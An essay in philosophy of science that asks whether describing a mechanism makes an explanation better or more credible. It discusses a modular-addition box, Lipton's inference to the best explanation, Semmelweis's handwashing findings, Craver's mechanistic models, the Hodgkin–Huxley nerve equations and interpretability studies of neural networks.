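# Mechanism and predictive fit in choosing between explanations

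## The question and the ideas it needs

Two explanations can fit the same observations equally well even though only one describes the process that produced them. Such a process, called a mechanism, consists of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. Philosophers of science disagree about whether describing the mechanism makes an explanation better, more likely to be true, or only easier to work with. Doctors face this question when a drug succeeds in trials but nobody knows how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also face it when they explain the behaviour of artificial neural networks by the representations and computations inside them.

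### The sealed box

A sealed box has two dials and a display. Each dial can be set to a whole number from 0 to 11, and the display shows the remainder when the sum of the two numbers is divided by 12. With the dials at 8 and 6, it shows 2. This is modular addition, which we also use to work out that a six-hour shift starting at eight ends at two. There are 144 ways to set the two dials. Three people offer accounts of the box.

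- Account A: the display always shows the remainder of the sum after division by 12.
- Account B: a wheel with twelve positions turns inside the box, by the first number and then by the second, and the display shows where the wheel stops.
- Account C: the box holds a table of the 144 correct answers and looks up the one that belongs to the setting.

All three explanations predict all 144 answers. A box that works as B describes must also obey the rule in A, so B entails A, and C entails A for the same reason. Accepting B therefore means accepting A and something more. *Inference to the Best Explanation* (Lipton, 2000) gives another example. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is true but nearly uninformative. A deeper explanation in terms of molecules and nerves does not compete with it, and a scientist may accept both.

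B and C compete, but it is hard to say why. They don't contradict each other as they stand, because a box could contain both a wheel and a table, each sufficient for the answer. Harman's *Competition for Evidential Support* raises the same difficulty with an example about a detective and a corpse. The hypothesis that Albert died of poison competes with the hypothesis that he died of strangling, even though a murderer might have done both. The poison hypothesis does not normally compete with the hypothesis that he died because his heart stopped, which may just fill out the poison explanation. Harman admits to having no clear rule for telling when one hypothesis fills out another and when it changes the explanation.

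In *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity*, Schupbach and Glass (2017) count two hypotheses as competing, given some evidence, if learning that one is true makes the other less probable. Suppose a factory puts a wheel in half of its boxes and, independently, a table in half, and that a box gives correct answers if it has either. Among working boxes, equal numbers have only a wheel, only a table, or both, so a working box has a wheel with probability 2/3. Once a buyer learns that the box has a table, the probability of a wheel drops to 1/2, the same as before anyone tried the dials. Because the table already accounts for the answers, they no longer give any reason to believe in a wheel. To keep the example simple, B and C will from here on each be a claim about the only source of the answers, so they cannot both be true.

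Another account, that the box follows the rule and no wheel turns inside it, is easy to mistake for A. It contradicts B, whereas A leaves open whether a wheel turns inside. Henderson (2022), in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, discusses a related puzzle, in which a hypothesis with one cause seems to compete with a hypothesis that adds a second cause, although the longer one entails the shorter. Henderson solves it by placing the competition between more general theories, one level up. For the box, we only need to ask what the shorter account is meant to exclude.

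Whether the mechanism wins depends on what it is compared with. The alternative may specify no mechanism (B against A), specify another mechanism (B against C), or deny the mechanism (B against "no wheel"). B cannot be more probable than A, since every way for B to be true is also a way for A to be true, but no such limit applies when B is compared with C or the denial.

### What "fits equally well" can mean

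Suppose a buyer has tried only settings whose sum is below 12. There are 78 of these, more than half of the total, and the box behaves like an adding machine on all of them. A fourth account, that the box simply adds, fits these data as well as A, B and C do, but one trial of 8 and 6 refutes it. Fitting the data in hand equally well is therefore a much weaker condition than fitting all inputs and outputs equally well. The wheel and the table meet the stronger condition, but the adding machine does not.

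Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw a similar distinction for interpretability research. They call an explanation's success on the data available when it was devised "accuracy", and its success on later data "fruitfulness". Testing for fruitfulness is a good guard against explanations tailored to existing data, but it can't distinguish B from C if the later data come only from more settings of the dials.

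Telling B from C requires opening the box. If B is true and someone pushes the wheel one position forward before the display registers it, the answer will be one too high at every setting. If C is true and someone changes one entry in the table, one of the 144 answers will be wrong and the rest will stay the same. An intervention sets part of a system to a chosen state to see what changes. B and C imply the same answers when the box is undisturbed, but different results under intervention. Account A by itself implies nothing about what an intervention would do.

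Researchers can run such experiments on neural networks with unusual freedom. A network is a long calculation arranged in layers of simple units, often called neurons. In the basic design, each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the outcome on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the numbers that the units compute, called activations, vary with the input. To intervene on an activation, a researcher stops the calculation partway, overwrites the number and lets the remaining layers run. The new number may be zero, which silences the unit, or it may come from a run of the same network on another input, which is called patching. Researchers can also change the weights themselves, which alters the calculation for every input. Anyone who has the network's files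 can read every number in it, but interpreting those numbers is hard.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied a case close to the sealed box in Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. It answers correctly 82% of the time when the question looks ahead by at most a year. Its activations for the names of the months lie on a circle, so the natural guess was that it uses a twelve-position wheel. Alternatively, the model could do an ordinary sum, six plus eight is fourteen, and then convert 14 into February, which is also the answer the wheel would give.

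The two explanations predict different results under patching. A wheel that records only its position cannot distinguish a sum of 3 from a sum of 15, because both stop at March. Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activations from month questions into plain addition problems, at a layer about halfway through the model. In more than 60% of cases, the model then produced the sum that the ordinary-addition account predicts, or that sum plus 100, and it never produced a month. Questions with the same answer month but different sums produced different numbers. The extra hundreds and the failed cases are not fully explained, but a plain wheel cannot account for the difference between 3 and 15. The activations did contain a circle, but the model did not use it to do the addition.

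Sometimes rival mechanisms are both real, but in different networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, but with 59 numbers instead of 12. Some networks placed the two numbers on a circle and added their angles, as a clock does. Others found the midpoint between the two places on the circle and worked out which slice of the disc it fell in, hence the pizza. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both methods carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, much as two programs can search a maze by the same strategy but store their lists differently. If that is right, "clock" and "pizza" are rival descriptions of the steps a given network takes, but not of its strategy.

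### Better, more probable, more useful

People who prefer B to A may mean any of three things. They may mean that B is the better explanation, because it describes how the answers come about. They may mean that B is more probable than A, which is a mistake. Or they may mean that B is more useful, which depends on the job. A shopkeeper who wants sums needs only A. A repairer needs to choose between B and C, because fixing a worn wheel takes different tools from fixing a spoiled table entry.

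How good an explanation is and how credible it is are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "explanatory virtue" for features that reliably indicate truth, so in their usage a virtue makes an explanation both better and more credible. This definition leaves open whether mechanism reliably indicates truth. They also require every valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability to trace a causal chain step by step. An account like A, offered for a network, would fail that requirement however well it predicted.

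Knowing the mechanism is most clearly useful when the next input may be unlike the earlier ones. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, imagine a doctor who consults an AI model about a puzzling patient. The model scores 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnoses. It could get that score while relying heavily on superficial cues, and the doctor cannot tell from the score whether the model is right about this patient. The doctor could look up how the model did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what the disease is, which is what the doctor is trying to find out. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that trust in a new case has to rest on the process that produces the answers, because that process persists from case to case. This is a good argument for wanting to know the mechanism, but it does not show that the doctor could learn it in time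 to help the patient. Also, by their account, a language model's answer usually comes from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, so a doctor who learned of one sound mechanism would still not know whether it had produced the answer.

### Inference to the best explanation, and Bayes' theorem

Inference to the best explanation, or IBE, connects explanation with truth. It means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence, provided it is good enough. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described a step he called abduction, which goes from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would make the fact a matter of course. He claimed only that this gives "reason to suspect" that the hypothesis is true. Harman appears to have coined the newer name in 1965, according to Cabrera's *Inference to the Best Explanation*. He went further than Peirce and allowed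 the inference that a hypothesis is true because it explains the evidence better than any rival would.

The proviso "good enough" is needed because the best of several bad explanations may deserve no belief. Lipton adds that we use the inference to choose only among competing explanations, so we can use it to choose B over C but have no reason to choose between A and B, which don't compete. "Best" also needs clarifying, because Lipton distinguishes the "loveliest" explanation, which would give the most understanding, from the "likeliest", which is the most probable.

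Defenders of IBE think it can decide between hypotheses that make exactly the same predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, a medium once thought to carry light. The two theories make the same predictions, but many philosophers consider special relativity more credible because it explains the predicted results better, mainly by doing without the ether.

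Probability theory has its own account of how evidence bears on hypotheses, and it makes no mention of explanation. Write P(B) for the probability of account B before some evidence E comes in; this is its prior. P(E | B), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if B is true. P(B | E), the posterior, is the probability of B once the evidence is in. Bayes' theorem relates them:

P(B | E) = P(B) × P(E | B) / P(E)

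The same equation holds for C. Dividing one by the other removes P(E), which is often the hardest term to estimate, and leaves the theorem in its odds form:

P(B | E) / P(C | E) = [P(B) / P(C)] × [P(E | B) / P(E | C)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose that, before anyone touches the dials, B has a probability of 0.3 and C of 0.1, and that a run of 144 correct answers has an overall probability of 0.5. Both accounts make the run certain, so both likelihoods are 1. After the run, B rises to 0.6 and C to 0.2. Both gain because the answers eliminate or weaken other possibilities, such as a box that simply adds, but the odds of B against C remain 3 to 1.

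Suppose someone then holds the box to one ear and hears it click. If the probability of a click is 0.8 with a wheel inside and 0.1 with a table, the likelihood ratio is 8, and the odds in favor of the wheel rise to 24 to 1. The click is an observation like any other, and B and C don't fit it equally well. Given only the 144 answers, a preference for the wheel can come only from the priors, so anyone who thinks mechanism has evidential value has to show how it affects the priors.

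## Lipton's case for mechanism as a mark of the best explanation

The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguishes an explanation's likeliness, which is its probability given all the evidence, from its loveliness, which is how much understanding it would provide if it were true. Opium's "dormative power" is a likely explanation of the sleep it causes, but not a lovely one. It is almost certainly true because it amounts to little more than saying that something about opium makes people sleepy, and for the same reason it provides little understanding.

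An explanation can also be lovely but unlikely. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, adapts an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which two people pick wild mushrooms, eat them and fall ill a few hours later. Poisonous mushrooms would explain the illness. If CIA agents had poisoned their wine, that would explain it just as well, but we don't believe this explanation because it is so improbable.

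The "best" in IBE could refer to either quality. Lipton rejects likeliness, even though scientists presumably accept the hypothesis they consider most probable, because it would make the rule empty. A theory of inference is supposed to explain how scientists judge probability. Saying that they pick the likeliest explanation doesn't do this, just as telling a trainee cook that great chefs make the tastiest food doesn't explain how to cook. Lipton adds that Inference to the Likeliest Explanation would itself be a dormative-power explanation of science.

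He therefore takes "best" to mean loveliest. On his view, scientists use the understanding that a hypothesis would provide as a guide to whether it is true. This claim could turn out to be false, so it is at least not trivial. Defending it involves three challenges, which Lipton takes in order:

1. Identification: find the features, or virtues, that make an explanation lovely.
2. Matching: show that the explanations with these virtues tend to be the ones that scientists judge likely.
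3. Guiding: show that scientists judge them likely because they are lovely, and not for some other reason that happens to favor the same explanations.

### What Lipton says about mechanism

Lipton lists five virtues of explanations. Better explanations cover more types of phenomena (scope), explain them more exactly (precision), give more information about underlying causes and processes (mechanism), bring together phenomena that seemed unrelated (unification), or simplify our overall picture of the world (simplicity). He admits that philosophers have no agreed analysis of unification or simplicity. Some suspect that the same explanation can be simple in one formulation and complex in another, which would make simplicity a property of the wording rather than the hypothesis.

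Lipton makes no such admission about mechanism, but he says very little about it. In his 2000 article he puts it on the list and remarks that hypotheses that specify a mechanism seem to be better supported than those that don't. He goes slightly further in the second edition of his book (2004). Walker (2008), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Science*, quotes the main sentence, in which Lipton holds that knowing how a cause worked gives us more understanding than merely knowing what it was. Lipton illustrates this with a single medical case and adds that a good explanatory inference can do without a mechanism. Walker, who defends IBE, calls the treatment disappointing. Gijsbers, who attacks IBE, points out that the 200-page book spends only about half a page on the whole list of virtues.

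Lipton's sentence about understanding is hard to dispute. Someone who knows how opium acts on the nerves understands its effect better than someone who knows only that it has one. But Lipton also needs mechanism to be a sign of truth, and he defends that only by remarking that hypotheses describing a mechanism seem better supported. The opium example can't help him, because the dormative power and the deeper explanation don't compete. Mechanism also can't decide between a wheel and a lookup table as the source of a sealed box's answers, since both accounts specify a mechanism. It can guide a choice only when one of two competing hypotheses describes more of a mechanism than the other.

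Lipton's case for matching is also mostly an appeal to plausibility. He suggests that the features that make explanations lovely also seem to count in a hypothesis's favor, and he doesn't require the overlap to be perfect. In the book, he argues that if IBE describes our reasoning well, loveliness and likeliness will tend to go together. That is true, but it doesn't help a reader who doubts that IBE describes our reasoning well.

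### The two arguments for guiding

The better Lipton does at matching, the harder guiding becomes. If he persuades the follower of another theory of inference that lovely explanations are the ones that theory recommends, the follower can reply that the theory is sufficient and loveliness adds nothing. Scholl (2014) recounts in *Inference to the Best Explanation in the Catch-22* that Lipton called this a catch-22. Precision is an example. A precise prediction is less probable in advance than a vague one, so its success supports a hypothesis more strongly. This follows from the probability calculus without any mention of understanding.

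The first of Lipton's two answers is that the rival theories do badly. If induction meant only expecting more of the same, an astronomer could infer from one star's reddened light that the next star's light will be red too, but could never infer that the stars are moving away from us. Another rival holds that a hypothesis gains support whenever something it entails turns out to be true. But "all ravens are black" entails "either all ravens are black or the sun will rise tomorrow", so tomorrow's sunrise would make that statement true and thereby support the claim about ravens. IBE allows the inference to moving stars and blocks the one about ravens, because the color of ravens would not explain a sunrise. This is an advantage over those two theories, but less of one over Bayes' theorem. The sunrise fails to support the claim under Bayes' theorem too, since the sun is no more likely to rise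 if ravens are black.

His other answer is an analogy with natural selection. Darwin explained that organisms tend to suit their environments because selection preserved the ones that did. Similarly, if scientists select hypotheses for their loveliness, the hypotheses they judge likely will tend to be lovely. If they select on other grounds, the match between loveliness and judged likeliness needs another explanation. Lipton thinks he has met the challenge unless his opponents can provide one.

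The analogy can at most explain why scientists believe lovely hypotheses. It gives no reason to think that these hypotheses are true, and Lipton doesn't claim that it does. He asks, "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" and replies that every other method of induction faces a similar mystery.

In 1995 the philosopher Eric Barnes offered another explanation of the match between loveliness and likeliness. He argued that our general picture of what causes what is responsible for both judgements, and that neither guides the other. One of his examples concerns mechanism. In Walker's retelling, a man called Harry hits one dog, Fido, but not another, Bozo. Perhaps Fido bit him and Bozo didn't, or perhaps Fido, unlike Bozo, reminded him of a childhood pet. The bite is the lovelier explanation because it comes with a familiar mechanism, that people lash out at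 whatever hurts them. It is also the likelier one. Barnes then gives the childhood story a mechanism too: the pet had befriended Harry's worst enemy, Harry suppressed his hatred for years, and the sight of Fido released it. According to Barnes, this story would now provide as much understanding as the bite if it were true, but we still consider it much less probable, because we have plenty of evidence that bites provoke blows and hardly any for the other sequence.

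Walker replies that the two stories were never equally lovely, because a familiar mechanism gives more understanding than an unfamiliar one, and our background beliefs determine which mechanisms are familiar. This reply preserves the match between loveliness and likeliness but makes the claim much less interesting. If evidence that a mechanism is common already counts toward an explanation's loveliness, then judging its loveliness partly means judging its likeliness. Walker answers that all inductive reasoning depends on background belief, so this dependence isn't a special fault of IBE. That is fair, but it doesn't justify keeping mechanism on the list, since the childhood story became no more credible when it acquired a detailed mechanism.

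### "Why this rather than that?"

Contrastive explanation is the most fully developed part of Lipton's theory. He observes that when we ask why something happened, we often mean why it happened rather than something else. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than broke the glass.

The choice of contrast also determines which causes are worth citing. Paresis is a partial paralysis that some people with untreated syphilis develop. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones didn't, the syphilis can explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, but it can't explain why Smith rather than Doe did if Doe also had untreated syphilis and didn't develop paresis. Lipton's general condition in the book is that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that had no counterpart in the case where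 Q didn't happen.

This helps with matching, because contrasts in a question often correspond to contrasts in the evidence. A controlled experiment compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't, and a good contrastive explanation identifies the difference responsible. Whether the condition has anything to do with loveliness is less clear. Walker objects that it determines whether something counts as a contrastive explanation at all, not whether one such explanation is better than another. Syphilis, for example, doesn't answer the question about Smith and Doe at all, so it can't be an unlovely answer to it.

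### Childbed fever in Vienna

Lipton's main example is the work of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at Vienna's maternity hospital from 1846 to 1849. The hospital had two wards, one for training medical students and one for midwives. Childbed fever killed on average about 10% of the women who gave birth in the students' ward, and in some months as many as 30%. In the midwives' ward it killed little more than 3%. *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* (Scholl, 2012) takes these figures from Semmelweis's own tables, which it uses to reconstruct his reasoning.

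Many doctors blamed the deaths on something in the atmosphere. Philosophers usually have Semmelweis dismiss this idea at once, since both wards shared the same air. But its defenders could reply, in line with textbooks of the time, that the air did harm only in combination with local conditions. Semmelweis therefore also compared the same month in different years. In the students' ward, the death rate for January was 20.84% in 1842 and 3.21% in 1847. Every calendar month had good and bad years, so neither season nor weather seemed to matter.

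Overcrowding was another possible cause. The midwives' ward was, if anything, more crowded, because women knew the reputation of the students' ward and tried to avoid it. Semmelweis also measured crowding within the students' ward by the number of births each month. The busiest month was January 1846, with 336 births and 45 deaths, a rate of 13.39%. Of the 76 months he tabulated, 24 had fewer births than January 1846 but a higher death rate. This is weaker evidence than he took it to be, because crowding might cause harm only once it reaches a certain level, and further crowding might add no more.

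Semmelweis considered whether the students examined women more roughly than the midwives did, and found that they didn't. He also considered whether the priest frightened the women into illness, since he rang a bell as he walked through the students' ward on his way to the dying, but didn't pass through the midwives' ward. Semmelweis persuaded the priest to take another route and stop ringing the bell, but the death rate did not change. Aizawa (2025), in *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*, notes that this test depended on knowing which ward had the higher rate. If Semmelweis had known only that the rates differed, he could not have told which ward the priest should avoid.

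Finally, he noticed that doctors and students often came to the ward after dissecting corpses, which the midwives never did. He thought they might be carrying matter from the corpses on their hands. In May 1847 he made them wash their hands in a solution of chlorinated lime, and deaths in the students' ward fell to about the level of the midwives' ward. He assured his readers that nothing else in the ward's procedures had changed. A critic in Copenhagen, Professor Levy, objected that seven good months might be one of the lulls that every maternity ward has from time to time. When Semmelweis published his main book in 1861, he could reply with more than twelve years of results.

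### Whether loveliness did any work

Lipton reads Semmelweis's reasoning as a series of contrastive explanations. Semmelweis asked why women fell ill in one ward rather than the other, and set aside hypotheses that did not distinguish the wards, even though they were logically compatible with the deaths. The infection hypothesis explained this contrast, and later also the contrast between the months before and after handwashing began.

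Gijsbers accepts the facts but describes the reasoning as three tests: whether background knowledge rules the hypothesis out, whether the supposed cause differs between the wards, and whether removing that difference lowers the death rate. Rough examination failed the second test because it hardly differed between the wards. The priest passed the second test but failed the third, because removing him did not lower the death rate. Matter from corpses passed all three. Semmelweis never had to ask which hypothesis would provide the most understanding.

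Lipton anticipated this objection. He conceded that Semmelweis had in effect stopped looking for the best explanation of the original data and found the only explanation of a larger set. If only one explanation is left, its loveliness compared with others can't matter. He replied that new evidence rarely refutes the losing hypothesis outright. More often, it is compatible with both hypotheses, but only one can explain it.

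Gijsbers has two replies. First, if the priest had been the main cause, rerouting him would very probably have lowered the death rate. Since it didn't, either he was not the cause, there was a statistical fluke, or a second cause took over from him. The last two are improbable, so the priest hypothesis becomes improbable too, without any appeal to loveliness. Second, Gijsbers returns to the mushroom example and supposes that a stranger's fingerprints turn up on the wine bottle. The CIA story explains them and the mushroom story doesn't, but this is no reason to reject the mushroom story, because someone in the shop must have handled the bottle. Failing to explain a piece of evidence counts against a hypothesis only if the evidence is also improbable on that hypothesis.

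I think the tests account for Semmelweis's conclusion better than loveliness does, but wanting an explanation still mattered. It guided his choice of which contrast to investigate and which differences to try removing, as Gijsbers grants. *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2022) challenges the assumption, shared by Lipton and many of his critics, that Semmelweis was an excellent reasoner. If he wasn't, his success is a poor model of good inference, whichever account of his reasoning we accept.

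Lipton also gave mechanism a role in identifying causes. Semmelweis's tests resemble John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one and infers that this difference is a cause, or part of one. But real cases always differ in more than one respect, and much else must have changed in the hospital after May 1847. Lipton argued that we pick out the difference that matters by preferring the one that would allow a precise, unifying explanation with a mechanism. He added that Semmelweis could not see any matter on the doctors' hands, so he had to infer that it was there because it would explain the deaths so well.

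In his later paper, Scholl answers both points. We can estimate how often unknown causes are at work by watching what happens when we leave the suspected cause out. Imagine a badly wired house in which any switch turns on all the lights. You can test your own switch without finding the others by leaving it alone for a while and seeing how often the lights come on anyway. If they almost never do, but come on whenever you press your switch, it works. In the same way, the years of low mortality after 1847 showed that other causes of the fever were too rare to account for the earlier deaths. Semmelweis could also smell the invisible matter. Hands washed with ordinary soap still smelled of corpses, and he used the smell to check whether the chlorinated lime had worked.

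### A mechanism, or only a cause?

Semmelweis securely established a cause that made a difference: washing hands in chlorinated lime prevented deaths. He also had part of a mechanism, a route from the corpse to the doctor's hand to the patient, which is what Lipton means when he uses the case to illustrate the virtue of mechanism. But Semmelweis didn't know how the fever developed in the patient's body, and he was wrong about what traveled along the route. Bacteria cause the disease, and sterilized matter from a corpse would have been harmless. Scholl mentions another possibility, which apparently nobody considered at the time, that the chlorinated lime might have been a cure that doctors passed on to their patients in small amounts.

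All three accounts fit the fall in deaths, and each specifies a mechanism, so having a mechanism could not have been a reason to choose one over the others. Scholl makes the sharper objection to Lipton that if explanatory merit had entitled Semmelweis to conclude that the matter from corpses was itself the cause, it would have entitled him to a false conclusion.

The hypotheses Semmelweis rejected had mechanisms too. In one, a priest with a bell frightens women who have just given birth, and the fear makes them ill. That explanation is about as complete as the one about corpses, which also doesn't say how the disease begins. So Semmelweis can't have preferred the corpse explanation just because it had a mechanism.

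Scientists also accept explanations that include no mechanism. Aizawa's example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's research on how nerve fibers carry signals. They concluded that an electrode damaged a fiber when it touched the wall from inside, because damage would explain their later readings. They couldn't say what the damage consisted of, but this seems to have done little to weaken their confidence.

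So the case does not support mechanism as a sign of truth, though it does support Lipton's more modest claim about understanding. Someone who knows about the bacteria can explain why the washing worked and why pus from a living patient could also spread the disease, as Semmelweis later suspected. Semmelweis did not think the fall in deaths had settled whether his own mechanism was right. He went on to experiment on animals, as he put it, "to confirm my views directly", and Scholl argues in his earlier paper that the full strength of Semmelweis's case depends on those experiments as well as on the results from the ward.

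## When describing a mechanism improves an explanation

Someone who knows that bacteria cause childbed fever understands the disease better than Semmelweis did. *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry* (Woodward, 2024) argues that science seeks explanations for their own sake. On Woodward's view, if a hypothesis would explain something well, that is a reason to test it but usually not evidence that it is true.

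### Parts, activities and organization

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, drifting and binding are activities. The organization matters too, because the molecules would not reach the receptors if the cells were far apart.

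The sequence must also have no gaps, so if a diagram has arrows from A to B to C, a complete explanation names the activity each arrow stands for. Other philosophers define mechanisms slightly differently, for instance as complex systems that produce a behavior through the interaction of their parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, most of these philosophers don't try to give necessary and sufficient conditions. A wheel that adds numbers inside a sealed box is a mechanism on any of these definitions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to artificial neural networks and adds that no single level of description is the mechanistic one.

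Describing a mechanism can make something intelligible even if the mechanism doesn't exist. In 1954 James Watson suggested that RNA has holes of various shapes and that different amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, fit into different holes. This would have explained how cells put amino acids in the right order. But biologists soon found that most of the RNA in cells hardly differs between species, so its holes could not account for the great variety of proteins. Machamer and colleagues still think that Watson's idea made protein synthesis intelligible, because it showed how cells might make proteins.

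Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, asks for more than intelligibility. He distinguishes three kinds of model, which the accounts of the sealed box can illustrate:

- A phenomenal model reproduces what a system does and leaves out how it does it. The rule that the display shows the remainder of the sum is a model of this kind.
- A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that would produce the behavior if they existed. Until someone opens the box, the wheel and the lookup table are both models of this kind.
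- A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that really produce the behavior. If there is a wheel in the box and it does the adding, the wheel account is one.

For Craver, a model is an adequate explanation only if it describes how the mechanism actually works (a "how-actually" model). Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply as well as a person can, but they don't explain how people multiply. Models also differ in how complete they are. A "sketch" leaves gaps, sometimes hidden by words such as "encode" or "process". Anyone who forgets that these words stand for something unknown has, in Craver's phrase, "only an illusion of understanding". A complete description of a mechanism would contain too much detail to be usable.

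Phenomenal models can be excellent predictors. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of some of the light that hydrogen emits, in ten-billionths of a meter:

wavelength = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

Setting n to 3 gives about 6562 angstroms, the wavelength of a red line in hydrogen's spectrum, and setting it to 4 gives about 4861, the wavelength of a blue-green one. The formula doesn't describe what happens inside a hydrogen atom, so it can't explain why the lines are there. Craver admits that someone might simply insist that it does, and that more examples of this kind wouldn't settle the matter.

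Craver therefore defends describing mechanisms on practical grounds. Someone who knows why a regularity holds can also tell when it will change or break down, which makes the system easier to control. Craver cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees could use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. When Povinelli put a trap in the bottom of the tube, three of seven chimpanzees learned to push from the end farther from the peanut. They kept doing this after he turned the tube over and made the trap harmless. This did them no harm, but they had apparently learned a rule without learning why it worked.

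In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) turn this view into a requirement on mathematical models. They argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than merely redescribing it, only if its variables plausibly stand for parts, activities or organizational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between the variables plausibly match causal relations in the system. The addition rule for the sealed box fails this requirement because it has variables for the dials and the display but none for anything between them.

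Siegel and Craver (2023) say in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that this requirement only separates models that reveal something about the mechanism from models that redescribe the behavior. Critics have often taken it to mean that a model must describe the whole mechanism, or that more detail always makes a model better, but Siegel and Craver deny both.

### The Hodgkin–Huxley equations

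The best-known test case is a set of equations for the nerve impulse. At rest, the inside of a nerve fiber is 60 to 70 millivolts lower in voltage than the outside. During an impulse, the inside rises to about 35 millivolts above the outside and then drops back. Hodgkin and Huxley studied this in the giant nerve fiber of the squid, which is wide enough to hold an electrode. They used a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage across the fiber's membrane at a chosen value while the experimenter measures the current.

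They found that a rise in voltage first makes the membrane more permeable to sodium, which flows in and raises the voltage further. The membrane then becomes more permeable to potassium, which flows out and brings the voltage down. In Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, they put this into an equation for the total current, I. In modern notation it reads:

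I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + g_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + g_L (V − V_L)

V is the voltage, measured from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the others are the currents of potassium, sodium and a small leak of other ions. Each of these three currents is a conductance (how easily the ions can cross) multiplied by the force driving the ions. For potassium, g_K is the maximum conductance, n⁴ is the fraction of it available at a given moment, and V_K is the voltage at which potassium has no net flow.

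The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time. For n, the rule is:

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where α and β depend only on the voltage. The reason for raising n to the fourth power was mathematical convenience. When the voltage rises, potassium conductance increases after a delay, but when the voltage falls, conductance starts to drop right away. The fourth power of a variable that follows this simple rule behaves in roughly the same way. Hodgkin and Huxley noted that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better but wasn't worth the extra complication.

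Hodgkin and Huxley also suggested a physical interpretation, in which potassium might cross the membrane only where four particles have all moved into position. If n is the probability that a given particle is in position, n⁴ is the probability that all four are. They warned that this picture was unlikely to be correct.

Hodgkin and Huxley set all the constants in their equations from voltage-clamp data and then calculated how the fiber would behave with the clamp off. Without further adjustment, the equations predicted with fair accuracy the impulse's shape, size and speed, and the period afterward when the fiber is harder to excite. The calculated threshold for an impulse was about 6 millivolts, while the measured one was about 8. The equations also overestimated how much potassium the fiber exchanges during an impulse, which Hodgkin and Huxley could not satisfactorily explain.

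Craver thinks that Hodgkin and Huxley's equations alone did not explain the nerve impulse. He cites their statement that the good fit must not count as evidence that the equations are "anything more than an empirical description" of the changes in permeability. They add that quite different equations would probably have predicted the results just as well. Craver also quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who observes that lookup tables could have replaced the expressions for the conductances. Such tables would predict the impulse without describing what opens the membrane to sodium.

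When Hodgkin and Huxley published their model of the action potential, nobody knew what let ions through the nerve cell's membrane. For years, "channel" was only a name for whatever did. Between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists at the annual meetings of the Biophysical Society would ask anyone using the word to state first that it had no mechanistic implications. Later research showed that channels are proteins that change shape when the voltage changes. Craver thinks these discoveries turned a successful model into an explanation, though he grants that Hodgkin and Huxley already had a partial one, since they knew about the ions and currents and could use the equations together with this knowledge.

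Levy (2014), in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, disagrees with Craver about this case. Right after the passage that Craver relies on, Hodgkin and Huxley write that fairly simple changes in permeability are "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena that their equations fit. Levy thinks that they left out the structure of the channels because their explanation didn't need it. That would make the explanation an abstraction, which omits details that don't matter to the question, rather than a sketch with gaps that someone should fill.

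According to Levy, the equations show how the behavior of a whole nerve fiber arises from a huge number of gates. Each gate lets through one kind of ion, is either open or closed, and responds to voltage independently of the others. A single gate opens and closes at random, but the total over thousands of gates changes smoothly, much as the proportion of heads settles over thousands of coin tosses. The shape of the gates doesn't affect this smoothness.

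Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for such gates. They first supposed that a carrier molecule moves sodium across the membrane, but this would have produced a large outward current at the start, and they found none. They also found that temperature strongly affected how fast sodium conductance rose but had little effect on its maximum. This fits gates that open faster when warm but don't become more numerous. In 1980, Sigworth and Neher published recordings from single sodium channels, which switched on and off in random steps. The sum of several hundred recordings resembled the smooth current through a whole membrane. This confirmed the idea of independent gates but didn't reveal the channels' structure.

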